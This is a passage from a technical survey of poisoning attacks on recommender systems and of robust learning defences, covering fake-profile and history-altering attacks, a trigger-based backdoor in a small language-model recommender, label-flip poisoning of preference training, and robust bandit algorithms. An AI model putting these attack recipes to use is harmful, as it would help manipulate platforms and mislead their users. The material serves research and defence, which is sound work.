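Invented skips, which are very effective against UCB, work only indirectly here. A record without a reward produces no update, so it doesn't directly make a competitor less likely to be recommended. But YouTube estimates β from the logs. If invented showings double a competitor's appearances there, its estimated β roughly doubles, and each of its genuine rewards counts half as much until the weight reaches the cap. An operator could prevent this by recording β when each recommendation is made, so that invented records couldn't change the weights of genuine ones.

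## Poisoning experiments on recommender models

The mathematical results above come from simplified learners, such as bandits with ten items and tables of Q-values. Experiments on recommender models use thousands of items and records of real users' behaviour, so they test more realistically how much a little false data matters. Many of these experiments involve reinforcement learning, but in two different roles. In some, the recommender under attack learns by reinforcement learning. In others, the attacker uses reinforcement learning to design fake behaviour, and the recommender may be an ordinary model that predicts a user's next item and never receives a reward. A successful attack on such a model shows that the fake behaviour was well chosen, but not that an attacker can manipulate a reward.

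### Attacks on recommenders trained by reinforcement learning

Experiments on stored datasets have shown that carefully designed fake records can promote an item in a recommender that combines reinforcement learning with neural networks. The attacker has to decide whether each fake user interacts with each item, which means 50,000 yes-or-no choices for 50 fake users and 1,000 items. These choices are hard to improve step by step because most single changes have no effect on the recommendations until one moves the target item past another in the ranking. One approach is to look for records that raise the target's position and leave the other items where they are, so that the recommendations otherwise look normal.

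The order of a fake user's actions matters more in such a recommender than in one that only counts which items people bought. Suppose the camping shop uses Q-learning with α = 0.1, and the stove has a Q-value of 2 for shoppers who have just looked at a tent. A fake user clicks on the tent, buys the stove and leaves. The purchase earns a reward of 5, which raises the stove's Q-value for these shoppers to 2.3. If the fake user buys the stove before clicking on the tent, the reward instead updates the stove's Q-value for shoppers at the start of a session, and shoppers who have looked at a tent get the same recommendations as before.

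Order also affects how genuine a session looks. If most campers choose a tent before cooking gear, a random order produces transitions that few real sessions contain. An attacker can rearrange a fake user's items to imitate genuine sessions, but the most natural order may not put the reward in the state the attacker cares about.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Detection on Reinforcement Learning-Based Interactive Recommender Systems*, also attacked a recommender that used reinforcement learning, but without changing its rewards or training. The recommender represents users, items and the relations between them as vectors (lists of numbers) and finds items by following links from one to the next. The attack slightly changes these vectors while the trained policy is choosing an item. It uses the recommender's estimates of future reward to identify the most harmful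 changes.

In Cao and colleagues' experiments on Amazon data for beauty products, 13.99% of users received at least one correct item among ten recommendations without an attack. The most effective attack reduced this to 6.60%, while the weakest left it at 13.75%. They also attacked only the steps in which the policy strongly preferred one action to all others. Attacking a third to a half of the steps was enough for a significant reduction.

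This is an evasion attack, and it requires access that a fake customer doesn't have, because clicks and purchases affect the vectors only through training. The reward in this system was also based on the similarity between the user's vector and the item's, not on clicks. The experiment therefore shows that a trained policy can be sensitive to small errors in its inputs, but provides little evidence about false engagement.

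### Attackers that use reinforcement learning

Designing a fake user involves a series of decisions that an attacker can train a program to make. The program chooses the fake user's items one at a time, and its reward depends on how much exposure the target item gains.

This reward arrives very slowly on a real platform. The program has to try many different fake users, but it gets the results only after the platform retrains its model. If the platform retrained every night, 10,000 attempts would take more than 27 years. *LOKI*, an attack on next-item recommenders first published in 2020, avoids the delay by training the program on a simulated recommender. The simulator also avoids platforms' limits on how often users can interact with the recommender.

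However, the program learns to exploit the simulator, so its fake users work on the real system only to the extent that it responds as the simulator does. An attacker can check whether they work by using accounts that imitate ordinary users and recording whether the target item appears in those accounts' recommendations.

Later attacks have kept this approach but changed the learning method or the goal. Agate, Lo Re and colleagues, in *Model-Agnostic Poisoning Attacks on Recommender Systems via PPO*, aim for more realistic fake profiles, because anomaly detectors can find unrealistic ones. They train the attacker with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, train an attacker to make a recommender's results less fair rather than to promote a particular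 item.

#### Changing real users' histories

Su, Nan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Potent but Stealthy* that creating large numbers of fake profiles is often impractical. Their attack, CREAT, instead alters real feedback by replacing a few items in real users' histories with the target item before the recommender trains on them. Each replacement removes a genuine record and adds a false one, although the losses may be spread over many items.

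Suppose Maya's history is tent, sleeping bag, lantern, boots, map, and the attacker wants to promote the folding chair. CREAT chooses which of the five items to replace. It favours positions where the items before and after are very unlike the target, as measured by the recommender's own vectors. This is meant to associate the target with many kinds of behaviour, so that the recommender suggests it in many situations.

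A second reward encourages variety among the fragments that remain between the replacements. If CREAT replaces the lantern, the fragments are "tent, sleeping bag" and "boots, map". For two fragments whose vectors have a similarity of c, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction, this reward is

ln(1 − c²)

The reward is about −1.66 when the similarity is 0.9 and about −0.01 when it is 0.1, so the attacker gets a higher reward by placing the chair between two unlike fragments than between two similar ones.

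A third term measures how far the altered history differs from the original, both as a whole and in short runs of neighbouring items. The program first learns which replacements have the greatest effect, ignoring detection. It then continues training with a penalty for conspicuous changes, which adjusts automatically to how far the program exceeds the permitted difference. Like the industrial recommenders described earlier, the method uses GRPO, which compares groups of attempts with one another, but here GRPO trains the attacker. The victim is a model that learns to predict the next item.

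Su and colleagues report that CREAT was effective in extensive experiments. They assume that the attacker knows the recommender's architecture and training objective, or has built a good copy of the model. They also assume that the attacker can alter real users' histories. A seller with fake accounts can't do this, so needing fewer accounts doesn't make the attack easier. An attacker might get some of this access by taking over real accounts or infecting users' devices.

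### Promoting an item by way of another

*IndirectAD* uses only fake accounts. According to the paper, earlier attacks typically needed fake accounts equal to at least 1% of a platform's users, or 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users. *IndirectAD* tests ratios of 0.1% and 0.05%, or 1,000 and 500 accounts on the same platform. At the average prices mentioned earlier, 500 accounts would cost from less than $5 to about $360.

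The attack relies on a trigger item, which appeals to the intended audience more than the target item does and is therefore easier to promote. Fake users interact with both items, so the recommender learns to associate them.

A simple recommender gives each user and item a vector and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Suppose Maya's vector is (1, 0), the trigger item's is (0.8, 0.1) and the target item's is (0, 1). Her predicted interest is 0.8 for the trigger and 0 for the target. Training on users who chose both items tends to pull the two items' vectors together. If the target's vector moves 30% of the way towards the trigger's, it becomes (0.24, 0.73), and Maya's predicted interest in the target rises to 0.24.

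To choose the trigger, the attacker trains a substitute model on part of the platform's data, then tests how easily each candidate item can gain exposure in that model. The attacker then adjusts the rest of the fake users' interactions to promote the trigger and the target together. The substitute was the same type of model as one of the three victims, WRMF, which factorises a table of users and items. The results for WRMF at a ratio of 0.05% were:

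| Dataset | Fake users | Users shown the target, no attack | Older fake-profile attack | *IndirectAD* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Books | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.381% |
| Amazon Arts | 4 | 0.013% | 0.013% | 0.029% |
| Steam (games) | 7 | 0% | 0% | 0.826% |
| MovieLens | 1 | 5.82% | 5.36% | 6.20% |

The percentages are shares of the users the attacker wanted to reach, and an item counted as shown if it was among a user's top 20 recommendations. The attack also worked against two neural networks that the attacker had not used as a substitute. On Amazon Books, it reached 0.095% of the intended users with one and 0.476% with the other.

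These effects are small in absolute terms. The three Amazon Books results for *IndirectAD* at this ratio are all multiples of 0.0952%, which would be one person in a group of 1,050. This suggests five fake users brought the target to about four real users. At a ratio of 0.1%, ten fake users raised the share to 1.143%, or about twelve people.

The MovieLens result is weaker still. The share of users who saw the target without an attack should not depend on the number of fake users, yet the researchers report 5.36% in one set of tests and 5.82% in the other. This difference is larger than the gain from the single fake user. The same is true for one of the two neural networks, so these tests can't distinguish the effect of the attack from ordinary variation.

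The trigger seems to matter. On Amazon Books at 0.1%, choosing a trigger by its existing rank among the intended users gave a share of 0.527%, about half the result of the full method, while the older attack without a trigger achieved nothing. The audience matters too, since the full method reached 1.143% of a group with similar tastes but only 0.402% of a randomly chosen group, where a single item with broad appeal is harder to find.

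The repeated pairing that makes the attack work also leaves a pattern in the data. When only 30% of the fake users had both items in their histories, a simple detector was worse at telling fake users from real ones, but the target's exposure fell by almost half.

### Poisoning a generative recommender

The victim models in those tests are much older designs than the generative recommenders that large platforms now use. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested a recommender closer to current industrial practice. It generates items as strings of codes, as Kuaishou's OneRec does, and uses a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It is trained first on users' histories and then with reinforcement learning.

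The attacker wants the target item to appear only after a user has interacted with one popular item, called the trigger. In one example from the study, the trigger is a digital caliper and the target is a metal clamp. Before the attack, the clamp was not among the recommender's 50 suggestions for a user who had just looked at the caliper, but after the attack it ranked first. Both versions of the model had completed the reinforcement learning stage, so in this case that stage did not remove the effect.

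#### How the attack chooses fake histories

Each fake history consists of one or two items chosen by the attacker, then the trigger, then the target. To choose the first items, the attacker queries the recommender and looks for items that it often recommends and after which it already ranks the trigger highly. The attacker aims to place the false association in a context that many real users will reach.

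Each candidate opening gets a score U based on these two criteria. The attacker then divides the fake histories among the openings in proportion to

exp(U / τ)

where τ controls how strongly the attacker favours the best openings. With two openings that score 0.6 and 0.4 and τ = 0.5, the better one gets 60% of the fake histories. With τ = 0.1 it gets 88%. Of the values tested on office products, 0.5 worked best, so concentrating on a few openings was less effective than using a wider range.

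#### What the trigger and the opening contribute

The experiments used two sets of Amazon data, on industrial and office products, and MicroLens, a collection of interactions with short videos. The targets came from the least popular fifth of the items and the triggers from the 20 most popular. Zhang, Duan and colleagues cut test users' histories off at the trigger and gave the same histories to a clean model and a poisoned one. They then measured how much more often the poisoned model included the target in its top ten. The table shows this increase in percentage points:

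| Dataset and share of fake histories | Random items, then target | Random items, trigger, target | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial, 0.5% | 0.3 | 19.9 | 36.7 |
| Industrial, 1% | 0.1 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Office, 0.5% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Office, 1% | 0.0 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens, 0.5% | 0.0 | 11.3 | 23.2 |
| MicroLens, 1% | 1.3 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

Most of the effect on the Amazon data comes from putting the trigger immediately before the target. Choosing the opening helps a great deal when there are few fake histories, but on office products at 1% it adds only 0.4 points, and random openings did slightly better than chosen ones in the top three recommendations.

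The two criteria for choosing an opening also differ in usefulness. In a test on office products, using the top three recommendations, openings chosen for popularity alone added 4.8 points, less than the 10.0 added by random openings. Openings chosen only because the trigger ranked highly after them added 11.2, and openings chosen by both criteria added 16.6.

A platform could make the search harder by limiting queries. On MicroLens, limiting the attacker to 20 queries cut the gain from 23.2 to 18.4 points. But random openings, which require no queries, still gained 11.3 points, so a limit would weaken the attack without stopping it.

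The 0.5% share also understates how much of the data about each target is fake. If each training interaction on MicroLens counts as one history, 0.5% is about 190 fake histories, or nine or ten for each of 20 targets. Each target had only one to five genuine interactions, so the fake ones outnumbered them. But the number of fake histories doesn't explain the result by itself, because the same number without the trigger had almost no effect.

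Some of the variation in these figures looks like chance. An attack that filled the opening with very popular items added 11.5 points on office products at 0.5% but only 5.0 at 1%, although doubling the number of fake histories probably shouldn't weaken it. The training settings list a single random seed, so it isn't clear how much retraining the models would change the results. AlignPoison's lead of 14 points on industrial products at 0.5% is more convincing than its narrow lead on office products at 1%.

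#### How many users the attack reaches

AlignPoison's increase of 36.7 points applies only to people who have just interacted with the trigger. If 2% of users have just done so, the target appears for about an additional 0.7% of all users. *IndirectAD* measures exposure across its whole intended audience, so its 0.381% isn't directly comparable with the 36.7 points.

An attack on such a narrow group is hard to see in a platform's overall figures. When 0.5% of the histories were fake, the share of correct recommendations in the top ten for histories without a trigger rose from 8% to 10% on industrial products and from 13% to 15% on office products. On MicroLens, it fell from 6% to 4%. An operator who saw only these figures might conclude that the recommender had improved on two of the three datasets.

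#### The role of the reward

The study provides less evidence about reward manipulation than the victim's training might suggest. In the second stage of that training, the recommender generates 16 candidates for each history, but Zhang, Duan and colleagues don't state how it rewards them.

The system could reward a candidate for matching the next item in the stored history, much as JD.com's OxygenREC-v2 does with items that users engaged with. A fake history would then determine the reward directly, because it makes the target the correct answer after the trigger. Suppose one of the 16 candidates matches and earns 1, and the others earn 0. GRPO's formula gives the matching candidate an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the others about −0.26, so the training update strongly favors the target.

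If none of the 16 candidates matches the target, all the rewards are zero and the fake history has no effect in this stage. The first stage therefore has to make the target likely enough for the recommender to generate it. If each candidate has a 1% chance of being the target, at least one of the 16 will match in about 15% of cases. An attack on this kind of system may depend on the recommender learning to imitate fake histories before the reward can reinforce the target.

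A system that rewards candidates with a learned reward model would respond differently, because fake histories could change the reward only if the reward model also trained on them. Researchers could measure how much each stage contributes by adding the same fake histories to the first stage only, the second stage only, and both.

### From stored interactions to rewards

Most of these experiments add or change some records in a public dataset, train a model and count how often the target appears. This makes attacks easy to compare under equal conditions, but leaves out several things that determine whether false behaviour would work on a platform that learns from clicks, purchases and dwell time.

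#### Access to the target item

In an offline experiment, the attacker writes down which items each fake user chose. On a live platform, a fake account may be able to earn a reward for the target item only after the recommender shows it. The music recommender described earlier, for example, gives no credit for songs found by search. If it showed a track in 0.1% of its recommendations, a fake account would need an average of 1,000 recommendations to get one chance to play that track for credit.

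This makes obscure items harder to promote than the experiments suggest.

#### Different kinds of behaviour

*IndirectAD* records only whether a user interacted with an item, and the sequence models learn from the order of interactions. None of them distinguishes a click from a purchase, although the camping shop gives a purchase five times the reward of a click and a purchase costs the attacker far more.

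An attack that needs only a few fake accounts can still be expensive. The average user in the Amazon Books data has about eight interactions. If the five fake users there had eight each, the attacker would need 40 interactions. Forty clicks would cost about 27 cents at the price used earlier, while 40 purchases of $25 products would cost $1,000. The attacker could recover part of the price of the five target items, as the Amazon sellers in the refund schemes did, but the other 35 purchases would be of other people's products at full price.

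The trigger-based attacks are especially sensitive to this difference because they need interactions with items the attacker doesn't sell. AlignPoison's fake histories contain up to four items, only one of which is the target. This hardly matters if a click is enough to count as an interaction. But where only purchases count, faking orders for the target directly might be cheaper than building an association with a popular product, even if it takes more orders.

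#### Ignored recommendations

A list of interactions doesn't record items that users saw and ignored. If a poisoned model starts showing a clamp to everyone who looks at a caliper, and everyone ignores it, the list stays the same. A learner that receives rewards gets more information, because it receives a reward of zero each time a user ignores an item.

Suppose a clamp has ten fake clicks from ten showings, so its average reward is 1. The recommender then shows it to 90 real users, and two of them click. A bandit's average for the clamp falls to 12/100 = 0.12, so the bandit may soon stop recommending it. A model trained only on interactions may continue to recommend the clamp, because its dataset just gains two more positive records.

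The basic form of REINFORCE doesn't correct itself this way, because it doesn't update when a recommended item receives no reward. Genuine rewards for other items have to displace the target.

#### One round of training

*IndirectAD* and *AlignPoison* measure the target item's exposure after the model trains on the poisoned data, but not after later rounds of training. A real platform would collect responses to the new recommendations and train again. A poor item might then lose its position within days, while a mediocre one might keep it because the additional exposure brings genuine clicks. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the cycle of recommendation, response and training, with simulated users or in a controlled test on a real service.

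Researchers who simulate users must decide how those users respond to items that their real counterparts never saw. If they assume that users often click on whatever is listed first, almost any successful attack will appear to sustain itself. Researchers could report results under several assumptions, including one in which users have no interest in the target item.

The datasets are also small. The Amazon Books data covers 21,965 users, and AlignPoison's training set for industrial products contains 36,619 interactions. *IndirectAD* and AlignPoison express the size of an attack as a share of the data, but neither tests how the required share changes as a single dataset grows. If the share stays constant, an attack on a platform with a hundred times as many users needs a hundred times as many fake accounts. If an attack mainly has to outnumber a target's few genuine interactions, the required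 share might be much smaller on a large platform. The false visits that Yang, Gong and Cai sent to YouTube in 2017 are still better evidence that an attack can work at full scale, even though the systems they tested have since changed.

#### Dwell time

None of the experiments described here manipulates dwell time. The Steam data includes how long people played each game, but *IndirectAD* uses only whether a user interacted with a game. MicroLens consists of videos, but AlignPoison's fake histories contain only the order in which users chose videos.

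The weight of a fake viewing can vary widely when the reward depends on how long the viewing lasts. In the music recommender's formula, a track played to the end earns 0.1, one abandoned after a tenth earns 0.01, and one finished and liked earns 1.1. All three would look the same in a dataset that records only whether an interaction occurred. Kuaishou's playing-time rule compares each viewing with the same account's earlier ones. A new fake account has few of those, so its scores may be unreliable, either too high or too low.

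Researchers could test this on a dataset that records playing time. They could keep the fake accounts and their items the same, set the target's playing time to 10%, 50% and 100% of its length, and train the recommender with each reward formula. The differences in the target's exposure would show how much influence an attacker gains from longer viewings, and whether that gain justifies the extra hours of playing time.

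## Learning algorithms that tolerate false feedback

The recommenders in these experiments treated every record as genuine. A robust learner is designed for data in which some feedback is false. It limits how far that feedback can change its recommendations, without having to identify the false records.

Most of the theory concerns bandits. The usual model comes from *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018). One of the paper's examples is click fraud, in which a bot repeatedly triggers an advertisement without clicking on it, to make a competing advertisement look better.

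### The corruption level

In this model, every item has a genuine reward in each round, and an attacker may alter any of these rewards before the learner picks an item. The corruption level adds up the largest alteration in each round:

C = Σ maxᵢ | r̂ᵢ − rᵢ |

Here rᵢ is the genuine reward of item i and r̂ᵢ is the altered one. For clicks, C is the number of rounds in which the attacker changes at least one item's reward. If the attacker arranges to delete a click on the lantern, that round adds 1 to C even if the camping shop shows the stove instead and no click is deleted.

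Regret here counts only genuine rewards, because a shop earns nothing from false clicks. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) explain in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* that some older algorithms, such as Exp3, keep regret over T rounds to the order of √T whatever an adversary does to the rewards. But that guarantee counts false clicks as income. When only genuine rewards count, an attacker who corrupts C rounds can make any algorithm lose an amount proportional to C. The attacker makes a good item and a bad one look identical for the first C rounds, so the algorithm can only guess between them.

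### Wider confidence intervals

Lykouris and colleagues start from an algorithm that shows all items in turn and drops an item once its average reward falls below another's by more than the sum of the two items' margins of error. A few false rewards at the start can make this algorithm permanently drop the best item.

False rewards that total C can move an average of n records by at most C/n. The robust version therefore adds this amount to the margin:

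margin = √[ ln(2KT/δ) / n ] + C/n

Suppose a news site has ten articles (K = 10). Readers click on the best one 40% of the time and on each of the others 30% of the time. With a million rounds (T = 1,000,000) and an accepted failure probability of δ = 0.05, the original algorithm drops a weaker article after about 7,900 showings, if the recorded click rates match the true ones. If the operator sets C to 1,000, this takes about 37,000 showings.

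Even if nobody attacks the site, it loses about 7,100 clicks by showing the nine weaker articles with the original margin and 33,400 with the wider one. The operator also has to guess C in advance, and the guarantee no longer applies if the attacker exceeds it.

### Randomised choices

To avoid the guess, Lykouris and colleagues run about log₂ T copies of the algorithm, called layers, and in each round pick layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). Later layers run less often, so they learn more slowly but receive less false feedback. If C is 1,000, layer 10 runs in about one round in 1,024 and receives about one unit of false reward on average. When a slow layer drops an item, all the faster layers drop it too.

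The regret is, up to a constant factor, at most

Σ [ K · C · ln(KT/δ) + ln T ] / Δ · ln(KT/δ)

where the sum runs over the weaker items and Δ is the gap between an item's average reward and the best item's. The algorithm doesn't need to know C, but the slow layers can take a very long time. In a million rounds, layer 10 runs fewer than 1,000 times. It would need about 80,000 runs to drop the nine weaker articles on the news site, which would take more than 80 million rounds.

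Gupta and colleagues improved the bound with an algorithm called BARBAR, which never drops an item permanently. It divides time into epochs and shows each item at random, with a probability proportional to 1/(estimated gap)². An item with an estimated gap of 0.5 appears one twenty-fifth as often as an item with a gap of 0.1. The algorithm estimates the gaps only from the previous epoch, so the influence of old false rewards fades. Its regret is, up to a constant factor, at most

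K · C + Σ (ln T / Δ) · ln( (K/δ) · ln T )

In the new bound, false feedback adds to the ordinary regret instead of multiplying it. With C = 1,000 on the news site, the old term K · C · Σ 1/Δ is 900,000 before logarithms and constants, and the new term K · C is 10,000. The site can lose at most 100,000 clicks in a million rounds, so the old bound is too large to be informative at this scale.

Gupta and colleagues' proof of the new bound uses constants that are too large for this site. With them, BARBAR's first two epochs would take about 530,000 rounds, and it would still be showing all ten articles equally often after a million. An operator would have to use smaller constants, for which the proof does not hold as written.

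### Why an additive bound matters

Suppose an attacker wants one of the weaker articles to appear in 99% of rounds. The site would then lose 0.1 × 0.99 × T clicks. If its algorithm guarantees a regret of at most

Σ ln T / Δ + K · C

the attacker can succeed only if C is large enough to make the bound exceed that loss. The table compares this minimum with the limit on the cost of the attack on UCB by Jun and colleagues, calculated with the same settings as in the earlier example:

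| Rounds | Attack on UCB costs at most | Attack on the robust learner needs at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,730 | 9,800 |
| 10 million | 1,930 | 98,900 |
| 100 million | 2,120 | 990,000 |

The amount of false feedback needed to attack UCB grows with ln T, while the minimum needed to attack the robust learner grows in proportion to T. The example sets the constant in front of K · C to 1. With a constant of 10, the guaranteed minimum for a million rounds would be only about 980, less than the limit for UCB, but it would still grow tenfold whenever T does.

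To succeed, an attacker must falsify the feedback in at least roughly Δ/K of all rounds, where Δ is the gap and K is the number of articles. With a gap of 0.1, that is 1% of rounds for ten articles but only 0.01% for a thousand. The bound therefore guarantees little protection in a large catalogue of similar items, although an attack that exceeds the minimum won't necessarily succeed.

### When the attacker sees the recommendation first

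These guarantees for randomised algorithms assume that the attacker commits to the false rewards before the learner draws an item. In the attacks by Jun and colleagues, the attacker sees the learner's choice first. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) show how much the order matters in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. An attacker who sees the choice can lower the best item's reward only when that item is drawn, which may take only about ln T interventions over T rounds. An attacker who has to commit first must prepare a false reward for the best item in every round, so the total corruption is proportional to T.

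Randomisation works by making the attacker waste effort on items that the learner doesn't show. An attacker who sees which item the learner has chosen before falsifying the feedback avoids this waste, so the proofs for the layered algorithm and BARBAR no longer apply.

The realistic assumption depends on what the attacker can alter. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) gives a malicious user as an example of the stronger attacker, because users see a recommendation before they respond. But someone with a fake account could also plan a response to every possible item in advance, which fits the weaker model provided that every fake visit counts towards C. A fake account may need many visits before the site shows it the right item, whereas someone who can alter the feedback of all genuine users only has to wait. The objection is therefore most serious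 for tampering inside the platform. Neither model covers fake accounts that can add records for items the site never showed them, as in the attacks by Zeng and colleagues.

### What survives the stronger attacker

Wider confidence intervals don't depend on randomisation. Wang and colleagues prove that they still work when the attacker sees the item first, with a regret of order

Σ ln T / Δ + K · C

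if the operator knows an upper limit on C. For this attacker, C counts only changes to the item shown. Wang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid a loss of order K · C, so seeing the choice can make the same budget up to K times as damaging.

Without a known limit on the attacker's budget, an algorithm can gain protection only by performing worse when nobody attacks. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020) prove in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* that if an algorithm guarantees a regret of R without an attack, a budget of 2R can be enough to make its regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

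Suppose a site chooses between two articles whose average clicks per showing differ by 0.1. A learner with a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds shows the worse article about 10,000 times. If an attacker lowers the better article's average reward by 0.2 whenever it appears, that article looks worse by 0.1, so the learner shows it only about 10,000 times. The attacker has changed the rewards by a total of about 2,000, and the site has lost about 99,000 clicks.

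An algorithm that withstands a budget of 10,000 must therefore have an ordinary regret of more than 5,000. For this attacker to need a budget proportional to T, the ordinary regret must also grow in proportion to T. The combination in the table above, low ordinary regret and a required attack budget proportional to T, is therefore possible only against the weaker attacker.

The algorithms fall into the following groups. The bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

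| Algorithm | Attacker sees the item first | Operator must know C | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers (Lykouris and colleagues) | No | No | K · C · Σ 1/Δ |
| BARBAR (Gupta and colleagues) | No | No | Σ 1/Δ + K · C |
| Wider intervals (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Σ 1/Δ + K · C |
| Phased elimination (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | No | √(KT) + K · C² |

In the last row, ordinary regret rises from order ln T to order √T. For the news site and 100 million rounds, Σ ln T / Δ is about 1,660 and √(KT) is about 31,600. The protection is also limited, because at C = 100 the second term is already 100,000, the most the site can lose in a million rounds. An operator could accept higher ordinary regret in exchange for more protection. For an algorithm with ordinary regret of order T^(2/3), Wang and colleagues' lower bound would allow the damage to grow with C^1.5 instead of C².

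Shiliang Zuo instead measures protection by the competitive ratio, which compares the learner's reward with the best possible reward. Zuo draws on behavioural economics and on smoothed analysis, which studies algorithms under small random disturbances. The two simple defences Zuo presents use "smoothed responses", and their competitive ratio can be arbitrarily close to 1. With a ratio of 0.99, the news site could still lose 4,000 of its 400,000 possible clicks in every million rounds. This regret is proportional to T, so the result is compatible with the limit that Bogunovic and colleagues proved.

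### Learners that use features

A factor of K is a serious weakness when the catalogue contains a million items. Linear models avoid it by describing each item with d features and estimating one weight per feature, so feedback on one item also provides information about others.

The algorithm of Bogunovic and colleagues works in epochs that roughly double in length. In each epoch, it chooses a small set of items whose features together reveal all the weights, and shows each of them at least a minimum number of times. It averages the rewards for each item, estimates the weights from these averages, and drops items that fall behind by more than a margin widened for C. It uses only the current epoch's data, so earlier false rewards don't affect the new estimates. The attacker may see the item first. If the operator knows C, the regret is of order

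√( dT · ln(k/δ) ) + C · d^(3/2) · ln T

where k is the number of items. With 20 features and a million rounds, each unit of false reward adds about 1,200 to the bound, before constants, instead of the million that K · C would add for a million items. The catalogue's size matters only through a logarithm. This advantage depends on rewards really being a linear function of the features.

When C is unknown, the algorithm begins with wide margins and narrows them in later epochs. It may drop the best item, but only if a nearly equal one remains. The bound gains a term of order C². The theorem covers only budgets up to

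√T / [ 4d · (ln ln d + 18) · ln T ]

For 20 features and a million rounds, this limit is about 0.05, less than a single false click. A looser version holds for any C, but one false click adds about 76,000 to the bound. These results describe how regret grows over very long periods, so they guarantee little for a site that makes a million recommendations.

Bogunovic and colleagues also study a greedy learner, which always shows the item with the best estimated reward for the current user. It doesn't explore deliberately and doesn't know C. They prove that it is robust if users and items vary enough from round to round, because this variety provides the information a learner would otherwise have to get by exploring. A shop whose visitors nearly all want the same thing wouldn't have this protection.

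### Policies for the worst case

False rewards below the threshold described earlier can't force a learner that plans ahead to adopt a target policy. Banihashem and colleagues offer a defence that doesn't assume a limit on how much an attacker changes the rewards. It relies on the pattern that an efficient attack leaves in a stored set of rewards.

In the earlier example, the attacker made the smallest change to the camping shop's rewards that put the chair 0.05 ahead. An operator who assumes this can work backwards from the poisoned rewards (0.183 for the lantern and the stove, 0.233 for the chair). The true rewards must have been

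- lantern: 0.183 + a
- stove: 0.183 + b
- chair: 0.233 − a − b

for some a and b that are zero or more. In this case a is 0.117 and b is 0.017, but the operator doesn't know that.

The defence chooses the policy whose worst-case average reward, over all possible values of a and b, is highest. If the shop showed the chair more often than the lantern, a large value of a could make the average reward arbitrarily low, and a large value of b could do the same if the chair appeared more often than the stove. The chair must therefore appear no more often than either competitor, and the best policy within that limit shows each item a third of the time. It earns 0.20 per recommendation, compared with 0.10 for the attacker's policy and 0.30 for always showing the lantern.

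For longer sessions, the calculation also accounts for how often each policy leads to each state. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the chosen policy's true average reward is at least its average under the poisoned rewards, so the operator can calculate a guaranteed minimum. They also prove a limit on its shortfall from the best policy, provided that individual actions have little effect on which states follow. In the example, the limit is about 0.108 per recommendation, and the actual shortfall is 0.10, compared with 0.20 without the defence. This second guarantee depends on a more general condition, and if that condition fails, the defence can do worse than the attacker's policy.

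The guarantees hold only if the operator knows how users move between states, and the attacker knows the true rewards and makes the smallest change that achieves a chosen margin. If the attacker in the example lowered the lantern's reward by another 0.01, the defence would treat only the stove and the chair as possible best items, show each half the time and earn 0.15.

The operator also has to estimate the largest margin the attacker might have used. If the estimate is too low, the defence adopts the attacker's policy, and if it is too high, the defence may reject a good policy when there has been no attack. Suppose the recorded rewards of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 are genuine, but the operator allows for margins of up to 0.10. The defence then treats the lantern's reward as possibly false and shows the lantern half the time and the stove the other half, so the shop earns 0.25 per recommendation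 instead of 0.30.

In a simulated chain of four states, the defence scored 0.03, compared with 0.34 for the best policy and −0.42 for the attacker's. (The figure's caption appears to swap the scores of the attacker's policy under true and poisoned rewards.) In two somewhat larger simulations, the defence clearly improved on the attacker's policy as long as the assumed margin was large enough. Random noise added after the attack made the defence less effective by hiding the exact ties between competitors that it relies on. A more tolerant test for ties helped with noise but could lower performance without it. Rewards estimated from clicks are always noisy, so this sensitivity would be a serious problem for a recommender.

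### Tests under attack

Wang and colleagues tested their algorithms against the attack of Jun and colleagues, which continued until its budget ran out. In most cases, their algorithms had lower regret than earlier ones, especially when the budget was large. However, Jun and colleagues designed their attack for ordinary bandits, and an attacker who knew about the wider margins might use the same budget differently.

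*Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) extends robust learning to ranked lists under the cascade model, with a theoretical guarantee and experiments.

An algorithm that tolerates false rewards can still be misled in other ways. The context-poisoning attack by Telikani and Gandomi doesn't change users' responses, so C as defined above would be zero. In experiments on Yelp, MovieLens and a third dataset, it caused 2.8 times as much regret as other attacks.

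Research on language models faces the same trade-off between protection and ordinary performance. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies training on pairs of answers labelled with the one people preferred, when an attacker may reverse up to a known number of labels. One defence removes that number of pairs, choosing those whose reversal would affect training most, without trying to identify the false ones. This limits the damage, but removing genuine pairs biases the model even when there is no attack. A recommender that removed its most influential records might lose much of its information about new and rarely shown items.

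None of these tests took place in a deployed recommender. An operator could measure some of the drawbacks of a robust learner without staging an attack, by using it to make recommendations for a small share of users and comparing their genuine clicks and purchases with those of other users. To compare how well the robust and existing learners resist false feedback, the operator could train both on a copy of the logs with false responses added, as suggested earlier.

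## Detecting fake engagement and choosing rewards that are harder to fake

A robust learner limits the damage from false feedback but still trains on it. Operators can also defend the system outside the learning algorithm, by removing false records before training or by basing the reward on behaviour that is harder to fake. Both defences disadvantage genuine users, because filters remove some real records by mistake and stricter rewards ignore some honest feedback.

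### What detectors look for

*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* describes filters that learn from labelled examples of fake users, group similar accounts without labels, or estimate how far to trust each record. They all rely on fake behaviour differing from genuine behaviour in some way. The difference may appear in a single profile, in the order and timing of actions, or only in a group of accounts.

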